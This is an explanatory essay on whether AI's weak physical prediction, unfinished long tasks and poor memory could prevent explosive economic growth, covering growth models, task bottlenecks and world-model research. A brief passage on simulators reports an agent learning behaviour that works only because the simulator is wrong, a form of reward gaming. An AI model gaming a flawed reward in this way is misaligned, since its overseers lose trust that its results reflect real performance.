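# Could weak physical understanding, unfinished complex tasks and poor memory keep AI from causing explosive economic growth?

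## What explosive growth is and why it would need machines that can replace workers

Explosive growth means that world output grows about ten times faster than it did over the past century. World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of everything all countries produce in a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that sufficiently capable AI could bring about such growth within this century. Others doubt it, partly because AI systems are still poor at predicting what will happen in the physical world, finishing complicated jobs, and remembering the people they deal with, all of which a great deal of work requires. How much those weaknesses matter depends on how AI would speed up growth.

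The usual threshold for explosive growth is more than 30% a year, set by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu count a year as explosive only if output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds from wars or crashes. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu instead required at least ten times the annual growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. That would be about 20% a year if based on income per person in the richest economies, which has grown by about 2% a year, or about 30% if based on total world output, which has grown by about 3%. World output grew faster because the population grew and poorer countries caught up.

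An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 30% it doubles in under three, and the world would be a thousand times richer within a generation, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Clancy calculated that ten years at a lower rate of 20% would bring about 90 years of progress at the old pace, roughly the change from covered wagons to rockets.

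### The record that AI would have to break

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. Computing is the most awkward case for anyone who expects AI to be different. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but as Jones puts it, "you and I are not 100 million times more productive" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026). The great inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%.

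The steady growth rate looks less like a law over a longer period. By Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. The ancient numbers are shaky, and Davidson grants that many historians of growth see a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than a smooth acceleration. Still, the rate has risen tenfold before. After 150 years of steady growth, however, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to raise the rate when electricity did not, and they need to name a mechanism that electricity lacked.

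### The loop from output to workers and ideas

Growth models treat output as the product of labour, capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and ideas. A society can turn output into more capital by investing it, but it cannot turn output into more adult workers in the same way, so investment on its own eventually adds less and less to output. In Davidson's example, handing out more laptops raises production for a while, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one.

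Ideas differ from workers and factories because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubled its factories and workers, output would double even without new ideas. If the extra workers also came up with better methods, output would more than double. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880 in the richer countries, where families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. On this account, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra people.

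Machines that could do a worker's job would restore the feedback loop, because output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output and do more research. Factories can also build machines much faster than families can raise children. On Besiroglu's reading, electricity and computers did not restore the loop because they were not close enough substitutes for workers. They made workers more productive without increasing their number.

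An obvious objection is that ideas get harder to find, so that the research half of the loop might fizzle. Erdil and Besiroglu build this into their model. They write output as

Y = A·K^β,

where K is the stock of machines, AI workers included, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much output responds to more machines. From estimates for the American economy they take it that doubling research effort eventually raises A by only about a quarter (a factor of 2^0.32). Growth then accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines must raise output by at least 60%. The two factors, 1.25 and 1.6, multiply to 2, and anything beyond that is the "more than double" on which the loop runs.

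They also show that the loop could produce explosive growth with no new ideas whatever. Suppose an economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends part of the savings on AI workers, each of which costs c dollars to build and does the work of one person. With typical values for the American economy, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Their rough estimate of c is $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that value, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would just cross the threshold for explosive growth. This result assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain and that the machine can do everything an average American worker does.

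### How much of a worker the machine must replace

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. A task is automated when machines or software do it instead of people. Davidson compared a range of growth models and concluded that explosive growth would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in making goods and services, in research, and in putting new technologies to use. Automating a fixed set of tasks and then stopping boosts growth only temporarily.

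Explosive growth would need machines that can replace workers because tasks depend on one another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that if every task is essential, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. The tasks that machines cannot do become bottlenecks. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, raised this objection when he reviewed Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the better our technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do". Davidson accepts that a single essential task could in principle block explosive growth. But he replies that machines may eventually take over every such task, or firms may reorganise work to do without it. He put the chance that robots able to do any human task would bring explosive growth at more than one in three. Clancy and Besiroglu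 disagree about how far growth could run before the leftover tasks limit it.

"Any human task" is a demanding standard. Understanding AI gives the examples of fixing a leaking toilet and looking after a toddler, both of which a machine workforce would have to do. Software that did every job now done from a home office would raise output substantially, but probably not explosively, because most jobs involve doing something in the physical world.

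Some economists do take the possibility of faster growth seriously. Charles Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, though he expects weak links to delay the large gains. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement signed by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories warned that AI could bring a larger and much faster transformation than the Industrial Revolution.

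### The machines in question

Most of the argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to an input. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first and largest stage of training, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights until it predicts the next fragment of a word well. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so any information specific to the current task has to fit into its context window, the text and other input that it can process at one time.

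Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can take a very large number of attempts, which is more practical for writing code than for physical work such as plumbing, where a failed attempt can flood a kitchen. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a robot body. For example, a system that finds a plumber, books the visit and moves it when the customer falls ill is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to book one is not.

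### Three limits in one job

Take a heating engineer with some forty regular customers. One of them rings to say that the boiler has lost pressure again.

One claim is that AI systems cannot reliably predict how a physical situation will change, especially as a result of their own actions. Researchers call an internal simulator that makes such predictions a world model. Yann LeCun, the claim's most prominent proponent, defines it as a model that predicts the state of the world a moment from now, given its current state and an action one might take. Making such predictions is a different skill from describing the world. Suppose a heating engineer suspects that a system's expansion vessel, a small tank that gives heated water room to expand, has failed. If she is right but only tops up the system, the pressure will climb as the water heats, a safety valve will open, and the gauge will be low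 again by morning. A language model can produce this sequence because manuals describe it. But no manual covers how far one particular corroded nut will turn before the pipe twists with it, so she has to judge that by feel as she turns the spanner.

The claim about complex tasks is that AI systems too often fail to complete long jobs, in which each step depends on earlier ones and some steps go wrong. Such jobs demand much more than answering a question. A heating engineer who has correctly blamed the expansion vessel, for example, still has to shut off and drain the boiler, discover that the part in the van has the wrong fitting, order another, leave the house with some heat overnight, and come back to fit the part, refill the system, test it and write up the work. One careless step in the middle can spoil everything after it. LeCun ties this weakness to poor physical understanding. In Gamble's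 *AI for the Real World*, he says he does not understand how people can think of building agents that cannot predict the consequences of their actions. If he is right, the two limits have a common cause and might be overcome together. That is a conjecture about design, though, and we can measure how often agents finish real jobs without settling it.

The claim about memory is that AI systems do not reliably remember their dealings with a particular person and use them months later. A model can learn facts about boilers in training, because they are the same in every house. But the engineer also remembers that she patched this boiler in spring and promised to replace the vessel at cost if the patch failed, that the customer took offence when a rival tried to sell him a new boiler, and that he can't hear the doorbell. Training wouldn't supply these details, because they are private and most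 of them arose after it would have ended. A file of notes could hold them all, but picking out the old remark that matters today is harder.

An AI model that diagnosed faults from photographs and wrote invoices for a heating engineer would take over several of her tasks, but she would still spend all day travelling to jobs. It would make her more productive, as the telephone did, without adding a second engineer. Some limits also matter more than others, since a machine that couldn't remember the customer could still mend the boiler, but one without physical judgement couldn't.

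### Who makes the claims

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. In a March 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he named four things that intelligent systems need and that language models lack or have only in primitive form: understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Slides from his Harvard lecture that month, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), give much the same list under the heading "What are we missing?". The list had barely changed by 2025, when he announced his own company and promised, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, AI that would understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and be able to reason and "plan complex action sequences". His claim about reasoning has held up least well. By August 2026 Conversable Economist,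 which is not enthusiastic about forecasts of explosive growth, counted well-defined problems such as mathematical proofs among AI's great strengths.

These technical lists set out what a machine would need to reach human-level intelligence, and LeCun attaches no growth forecast to them. By "persistent memory" he means remembering and retrieving things in general, not just memory of people. When he talks about the economy, he argues from history. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted mass job losses. LeCun disputed this, calling AI "just another technological revolution". *Dario Is Wrong*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he also told the public to listen to economists who have spent their careers on the subject. One of the five he named, Erik Brynjolfsson, later helped organise the July 2026 statement, so following LeCun's advice would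 not necessarily lead people to his view.

The economic conclusion comes from a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, by Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher. They imagine an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. If writing became a hundred times faster, the economy might merely double, because people would still need buildings and construction would be no faster. They then look for the real economy's equivalents of construction, and put physical work first because housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend on it. They find it "highly unlikely" that growth could greatly accelerate without progress there. They add the many rare, high-stakes or poorly documented tasks on which automation projects tend to fail, which is close to the claim about complex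 work. They argue that the hurdles are "stronger together than they are apart", but not that explosive growth is impossible.

Ramani and Wang say much less about memory. Their closest point concerns tacit knowledge, the expertise that people have but never write down, and a customer's history with his heating engineer is at best loosely related to that. The argument that AI's poor memory would hold back a whole economy therefore has to combine LeCun's premise with Ramani and Wang's economics.

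## How a few tasks that machines cannot do limit total output

Whether a missing ability holds back one trade or a whole economy depends on how easily people can replace what machines cannot supply with more of what they can. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and much of the dispute over AI and growth is about its value. At the value Jones and Tonetti favour, output would rise by less than a fifth even if machines could do a third of the economy's work in unlimited quantities. That result assumes that the people who used to do the work find nothing else to do. If they move to other work, the gain could be about four times as large.

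### Tasks, machines and σ

The standard model has two layers. The lower one gives the quantity of each task:

Y_i = ψ_Ki·K_i + ψ_Li·L_i

Here Y_i is the quantity of task i, K_i and L_i are the machines and workers that firms assign to it, and the two ψs (psi) are their productivities. The plus sign means that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever does it more cheaply. If a machine that costs $20 an hour posts 40 invoices while a clerk on $30 an hour posts 15, the firm uses the machine. In this model, a task is automated when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker for that task.

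The upper layer combines the tasks into total output:

Y = (Σ α_i·Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Each weight α_i reflects how important task i is, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same however scarce or plentiful a task becomes.

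Suppose an economy has two equally weighted tasks, writing and building. It starts with one unit of each, so its output is 1. Machines then increase writing to 100 units, while building stays at one.

If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold, and writing makes up for building so well that people could do without buildings. If σ is exactly 1, the formula in this example becomes the square root of the product of writing and building, and output rises tenfold. An economy with no buildings would then produce nothing, but as long as it has some, more writing can raise output without limit.

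When σ is below 1, every task is essential in the sense that holding one fixed puts a ceiling on output. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as its quantity grows. As writing grows without limit, its term approaches zero and only the unchanged term for building remains. At σ = 0.5, output can never more than double, and the hundredfold increase in writing takes it to 1.98, close to the doubling that Ramani and Wang imagined for their economy of think-pieces and construction. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling is 1.35. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the quantity of the scarcest task.

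### From Baumol to weak links

Suppose writing and building each start with half of all spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If writing becomes a hundred times as plentiful, its price falls so far that it takes only 1% of spending, while building, now relatively scarce, takes the other 99%. Further drops in the price of writing would then save people almost nothing.

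The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and the growing share of spending on activities whose productivity rises slowly is now called the Baumol effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give farming and manufacturing as examples. Both became far more productive and now often make up a smaller share of GDP, while many services with slow productivity growth make up a larger share. Growth may therefore depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

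Another economist, Michael Kremer, proposed a similar idea in 1993, called the O-ring theory. It is named after the rubber O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger, which became brittle in cold weather in 1986 and destroyed the shuttle when they failed, however well everything else worked. In the theory, which Imas describes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a product's value depends on the quality of every production step multiplied together. Suppose quality means the chance of getting a step right. If a product takes ten steps and each has a 99% chance of success, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, they all succeed only about 60% of the time. No step can be better than perfect, so if nine steps are flawless and the tenth, which economists call a weak link, works half the time, half the products still fail.

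Aghion and colleagues combined weak links with automation, partly to explain why two centuries of automation had not sped up growth. An earlier model by Joseph Zeira set σ equal to 1, which makes income per person grow in the long run at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to machines. That share rises as machines take over more tasks, and growth would double if it went from one third to two thirds. But in the United States, neither growth nor the machines' share of income rose much for most of the twentieth century.

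With σ below 1, automating more tasks raises the machines' share of income, but the falling price of what machines produce lowers it, and the two effects can offset each other. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers end up with about two thirds of all income even though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. This fits the historical record, but so do other explanations. Acemoglu and Restrepo, for example, suggest that people may invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones.

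If weak links matter this much, past growth must have come largely from putting machines to new uses, and less from improving them at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The estimate is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's account of which tasks machines did in each decade. It also depends on σ. The loss is 57% when σ is 0.1. When σ is 0.5, the loss is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen.

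### What unlimited cognitive work would add

AI might make some tasks extremely cheap and leave others untouched. Jones and Tonetti work out the limiting case, in which machines do some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes. Suppose those tasks account for a share s of all spending today. In a competitive economy, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum in the output formula. When the quantity of these tasks goes to infinity, their terms vanish, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the change in output:

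new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula is convenient because spending shares are much easier to observe than the fraction of tasks that machines can do.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If machines produced unlimited software, output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and the calculation assumes that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19% (Jones and Tonetti print 18%). Spread over a decade, this one-off gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

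Assuming infinite productivity makes little difference when σ is low, because making cognitive work only ten times as plentiful would already raise output by 18.9%. The assumption matters a great deal at σ = 0.75, where a tenfold increase would raise output by 80% and an infinite one by 238%.

### When the displaced workers move

The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that the accountants and programmers whom machines replace do no other work. In practice, many of them would look for work in the tasks that machines cannot do, because those tasks would pay better.

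The simplest case is an economy in which people start out doing every task and are equally productive at all of them. If machines take over a third of the tasks, the same number of people spread out over the other two thirds, so each of those tasks gets 1.5 times as much labour. In general each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as much. Multiplying the earlier gain by this factor adds 1 to the exponent:

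new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive the same exponent in an appendix, showing that automation makes labour more productive by concentrating it on fewer tasks. With this effect included, automating a third of the economy at σ = 0.3 raises output by 78%.

The output gain for today's economy is probably between 19% and 78%. About a third of all income already goes to the owners of machines and buildings, and moving workers into new jobs does not add more of either. If displaced cognitive workers doubled the labour in all other human tasks while capital's contribution stayed fixed, the same output formula gives a gain of about 48%. Even this assumes that former accountants could wire houses or nurse patients as well as current electricians and nurses.

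Growth of 30% a year for ten years would raise output 13.8-fold. The table applies both formulas to three values of σ. It gives the gain from automating a third of the economy and the share of the economy that infinitely productive machines would have to take over to raise output 13.8-fold.

| σ | Gain from one third, workers idle | Gain from one third, workers move | Share needed for 13.8-fold, workers idle | Share needed for 13.8-fold, workers move |
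|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% | 93% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% | 58% | 48% |

If σ = 0.3 and displaced workers stay idle, tasks that machines cannot do would be enough to prevent a decade of explosive growth even if they account for only about one dollar in 450 of today's spending. If the displaced workers moved to those tasks, output would still rise 13.8-fold with 16% of the economy not automated.

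Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can never do the last 5% of tasks. They suggest that people may keep doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. They put the gain from perfectly automating the other 95% at 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. But if the whole workforce moved into the last 5%, the second formula would give about 72-fold. A small set of tasks that machines cannot do therefore limits output, but the limit could be high enough to allow a decade or more of explosive growth before the economy reached it.

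### How well economists know σ

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, which finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. When wages rise, firms can cut back on the tasks that people do or hand some of those tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first, so they give an upper limit for σ. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but not that 0.3 is more likely than 0.1.

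Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. Computing has become much cheaper and firms now use computers for far more tasks, yet the share of American private business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share. We can't tell from these figures how far below 1 σ is, because they reflect both falling prices and an unknown number of new uses.

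The measured productivity of capital is a third, odder clue, because it has fallen by about 1% a year in American private business since 1950 even though machines have improved. If σ is below 1, Jones and Tonetti can explain the fall as a by-product of automation, which spreads the available capital over more tasks.

Their choice of σ has varied. In January 2026, they used 0.5 in the slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which implies that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50%. By March they were using 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, in an essay Jones published that summer, AI replaces half of all economic inputs but raises GDP by only 19%, which is what the formula gives at σ = 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about one of Jones's talks, also reports 0.2. At that value, unlimited cognitive work, which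 makes up a third of the economy, would raise output by only 11%.

All this evidence comes from decades in which machines took over tasks slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that numbers fitted to such a period will hold for AI. One reason to doubt the estimates of σ is that they come from moderate changes in wages and prices, whereas the formula applies the same σ as the quantity of cognitive work goes to infinity. If design and planning cost almost nothing, builders might find ways to put up a house with far fewer hours on site, which would mean a higher σ. Or the last few hours might prove impossible to save, and σ would stay low. Past data can't settle this, because no economy has ever had so much cognitive work.

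Another weak point is that Jones and Tonetti assume the list of tasks never changes. They treat a tractor as a new way to till the soil rather than a new task, partly because adding tasks to the list could reduce output when σ is below 1. But a fixed list also makes every task on it permanently necessary. One of their examples of work that people may keep doing is professional sport, and a shortage of footballers seems unlikely to hold back steel production. Bayesian Investor similarly predicts that industrial expansion will not depend on any areas that still resist automation.

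A low σ also makes it very profitable to automate a bottleneck, because scarce tasks command high prices. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this incentive out, because new ideas in that model raise productivity across all tasks at once. Farboodi, Koh and Xia, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), model an economy in which machines improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks are complements, capital flows towards the ones with the least data, and machines eventually take over every task. The result requires that enough data can raise machines' productivity without limit at every task. Someone who doubts AI's physical abilities would dispute that. Coey also questions the assumption that people and machines only replace each other within a task. An electrician who works from an AI model's wiring plan still does the wiring but might finish in half the time, which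 would ease the bottleneck.

Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, which it predicts will happen around 2030, when general-purpose robots arrive. That seems too strong, because the same post expects energy to limit growth afterwards, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources as limits. At a low σ, a shortage of electricity would cap output just as a shortage of plumbers would. However, an economy can use its output to build more power stations, which it cannot do with plumbers.

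### Why one missing ability can keep a person in the job

Tasks within one job usually depend on each other more than tasks across an economy do. A household that can't get its boiler repaired can buy an electric heater instead, but if one step of the repair is missing, the boiler stays broken.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's multiplication to a single worker. In the version that Imas sets out, the worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. Call that quality q when she spreads her time evenly. A machine does any task it takes over at a fixed quality θ (theta). If machines take over k of the tasks, her output goes from q^n to

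θ^k × (q·n/(n−k))^(n−k)

Suppose a job has four tasks and a machine takes over one of them. The worker then has a third more time for each of the other three. If the machine does its task as well as she did, output rises by a factor of (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, and output falls only if the machine is less than 42% as good. Partial automation can therefore make a worker more valuable. But if a machine cannot do one of the tasks at all, giving it that task would reduce the output of the whole job to zero, so the firm has to keep someone to do it.

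Jones gives radiologists as an example. There are more of them now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans. Jones says that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages. Uber drivers are in a different position, because a self-driving car does all of their work.

The assumption that quality rises in proportion to time is optimistic. A heating engineer with four times as long for a repair won't do it four times as well. She would do more repairs instead, which would require more customers. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each could make ten and people still wanted only ten a day in total, nine workers would lose their jobs. So an ability that machines lack can keep some people in a job without keeping everyone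 who does it now.

Where the missing ability falls in the job also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, take the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI model can fetch, analyse and draft in one run, the data scientist has to check only the draft. If it cannot do the analysis, she has to check the data, do the analysis herself, hand the work back to the model and then check the draft. A gap in the middle thus adds an extra check on top of the missing step. A firm may therefore let AI do a step that a person would do better, to avoid interrupting the run.

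Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in how people already use AI. They combined ratings of which tasks AI could help with with data on which tasks people actually give to Anthropic's models. AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than would happen by chance. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, it does fewer of those steps when they are scattered. For most occupations, the researchers had to get the task order from a language model, but the pattern also appears in business processes whose order practitioners had written down.

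Firms can also split a job into separate tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, argues that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks that AI can do from the rest. Notes published by Princeton say that tasks can be held together by, for example, the need to coordinate actions closely, or knowledge from one task that helps with another. Where such ties are weak, the tasks that AI can't do may go to someone other than the person who has the job today. A heating firm could have an AI model diagnose a fault through a phone camera, order the part and write the invoice, and the firm could then send someone with a few weeks' training to fit the part. But Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a tightly bundled top job can survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

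The protection may also end abruptly. Imas imagines that automating a task costs a firm $10 million. If the job has nineteen other tasks that still need a person, the firm pays both the $10 million and the wages. If it is the last task left, the firm saves the entire wage. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs could become more and more valuable until machines learn the last task, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. For the heating engineer, that task might well be loosening a corroded nut without twisting the pipe.

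## How AI systems learn to predict the physical world

In mid-2025, the best AI models did little better than chance at judging whether an event in a short video was physically possible. By late 2026, the best were right about 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. On a newer test, which requires tracking a hidden ball through several moves by sound alone, no model tested did better than chance. How much these results matter for a job like loosening a corroded nut depends on how the models make their predictions and what the tests measure.

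### What a world model has to get right

For physical work, a world model must first estimate what cameras don't show directly, such as how firmly rust holds a nut that a heating engineer is about to turn. It must then predict accurately over many steps, not just the next one. If the job takes twenty small turns, the plan for the last turn has to account for the effects of the first nineteen.

In symbols, each prediction is

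s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the action, and f is what the system learns. To look further ahead, the system feeds its own prediction back into f together with the next action. A planner can try many sequences of actions on the model this way and carry out the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal.

*世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), traces the idea of a world model to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain rehearses events on a small-scale model of reality. In 2018 the AI researchers David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a learned imitation of a car-racing game, in which the driving program could practise.

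### How small errors grow

Suppose a model's prediction is off by 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction. Suppose also that the physics multiplies any existing error by r from one step to the next. After n steps the total error in millimetres is

e_n = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1).

A marble released in a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, so r is below 1 and old errors fade. When someone pushes a box across a floor, r is about 1 and errors add up. A broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans, so r is above 1 and errors grow.

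| Steps ahead | Marble (r = 0.8) | Box (r = 1) | Broom (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

A better model helps little with the broom, because halving its error per step lets it predict only about four steps further ahead before it is just as wrong. Checking the broom's real position after every step helps much more, because earlier prediction errors then don't build up. But checking can't undo a mistake. The engineer can inspect the nut after each small turn, but if the pipe has already twisted, it is too late. Long predictions therefore matter most where mistakes are hard to reverse.

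*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports the same pattern in a navigation test. Its world model, AVJ-WM, gets one second of video from a simulated house and has to choose a path to the spot shown in a target picture. It succeeded 77% of the time when the target was four seconds away, but 40% of the time when the target was more than nine seconds away and the plan also had to stop there.

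When it observed its surroundings and replanned every second, AVJ-WM reached over 90% of targets two seconds away, but under 2% of those five to ten metres away in other rooms. The same planner reached 46.5% of these distant targets when the researchers gave it the true values for how close each plan would come to the target, instead of the model's estimates. Errors in the world model therefore caused much of the failure, but a perfect world model would not have been enough for this planner to succeed reliably.

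### Predicting pixels

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo produce a clip from a text prompt, often with a starting image. In training, developers mix random noise into real videos and adjust the network's weights until it can recover the originals. To make a new clip, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in several passes. Most generators work on compressed video to save computation, but they are still trained to reproduce what a camera would record.

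Nobody writes any physics into this procedure. The hope is that a network has to learn how things move in order to continue millions of videos correctly, and some clips support that. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Veo 3 can generate a video of a basketball bouncing downstairs in which the ball falls realistically and deforms on impact. But a generator has no separate record of the ball's mass or speed that anyone could inspect or correct. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that an apple in a generated clip may fall because of the scene's physics or just because the prompt described it falling.

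Ordinary video generators also take no actions as input beyond the prompt, which makes them awkward for planning. A planner needs to predict the results of hundreds of alternative actions, such as pushing a little harder.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun thinks models should not predict pixels, because doing so wastes computation on details that can't be predicted. When a camera pans across a room, for example, no model can predict the pattern of a carpet that hasn't come into view. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the embedding of what is missing instead of its appearance. An embedding is a list of numbers into which a network condenses its input.

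During training, one network (the student) receives a clip with some parts masked, while another (the teacher) receives the whole clip. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A third component, the predictor, uses the student's embedding of the visible parts to predict the teacher's embedding of the masked ones, and training reduces the prediction error. The error would be zero if the networks gave every clip the same embedding, so designers add terms to the training objective that keep the embeddings varied.

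This approach needs little data about actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 first learned from ordinary video, and its developers then trained a predictor that takes actions into account on less than 62 hours of robot video. This approach can also be fast. Villar-Corrales and colleagues compared a small version of AVJ-WM, which predicts embeddings, with a large diffusion model that predicts compressed images. On one graphics chip, the diffusion model took 37 minutes to plan two seconds of movement, while AVJ-WM took under seven seconds. Both reached about 93% of their targets.

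The drawback of this speed is that AVJ-WM predicts only one future at a time. If a vase could fall left or right, a diffusion model can produce either outcome, while a model that makes a single best prediction tends to produce something in between. An embedding may also leave out a detail that matters, such as how rusty a thread is. As with the targets in other rooms, the distance between two embeddings can be a poor measure of how far a plan still has to go.

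LeCun's company, AMI Labs, tries to reduce the build-up of errors with a hierarchical model, H-JEPA. It predicts in coarse steps as well as fine ones, so a long plan needs fewer predictions. In October 2026, H-JEPA raised the success rate in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, 科技日报 reports. The gain is large and on the right problem, but a maze has few surprises and no rust or soft materials.

### Simulators that respond to actions

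Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video that responds to actions. When a user or an AI agent presses a key, the model produces the next frame accordingly. Ordinary video doesn't record which key anyone pressed, but the first Genie, from early 2024, learned controllable worlds from unlabelled video alone, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). During training, it inferred a small set of actions that would explain the change from each frame to the next. In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi's *Genie 4* (2026) announced Genie 4, which runs in real time with sound and what DeepMind calls "advanced physics".

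Such simulators could let an agent practise a job millions of times without causing real damage. But the agent can be rewarded for behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. In one of Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments, an agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, which was useless in the real game. Each frame also depends on earlier generated frames, so errors can accumulate, as in any other world model.

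A system's output can also look right without being physically accurate. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs distinguish renderers, which output pixels, from simulators, which output geometry and physical states, and planners, which output actions. Under these definitions, a system that outputs only frames is a renderer, however well it responds to the controls.

Developers can also write the laws of physics in by hand. Fysiverse, which a Chinese team released in July 2026, uses a conventional physics engine to calculate what will happen and a generative model to draw it. The engine's predictions always follow the laws of motion, but someone has to enter the masses and friction, and nobody has measured some of these values, such as the friction of a particular corroded nut.

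### Physics from text and images

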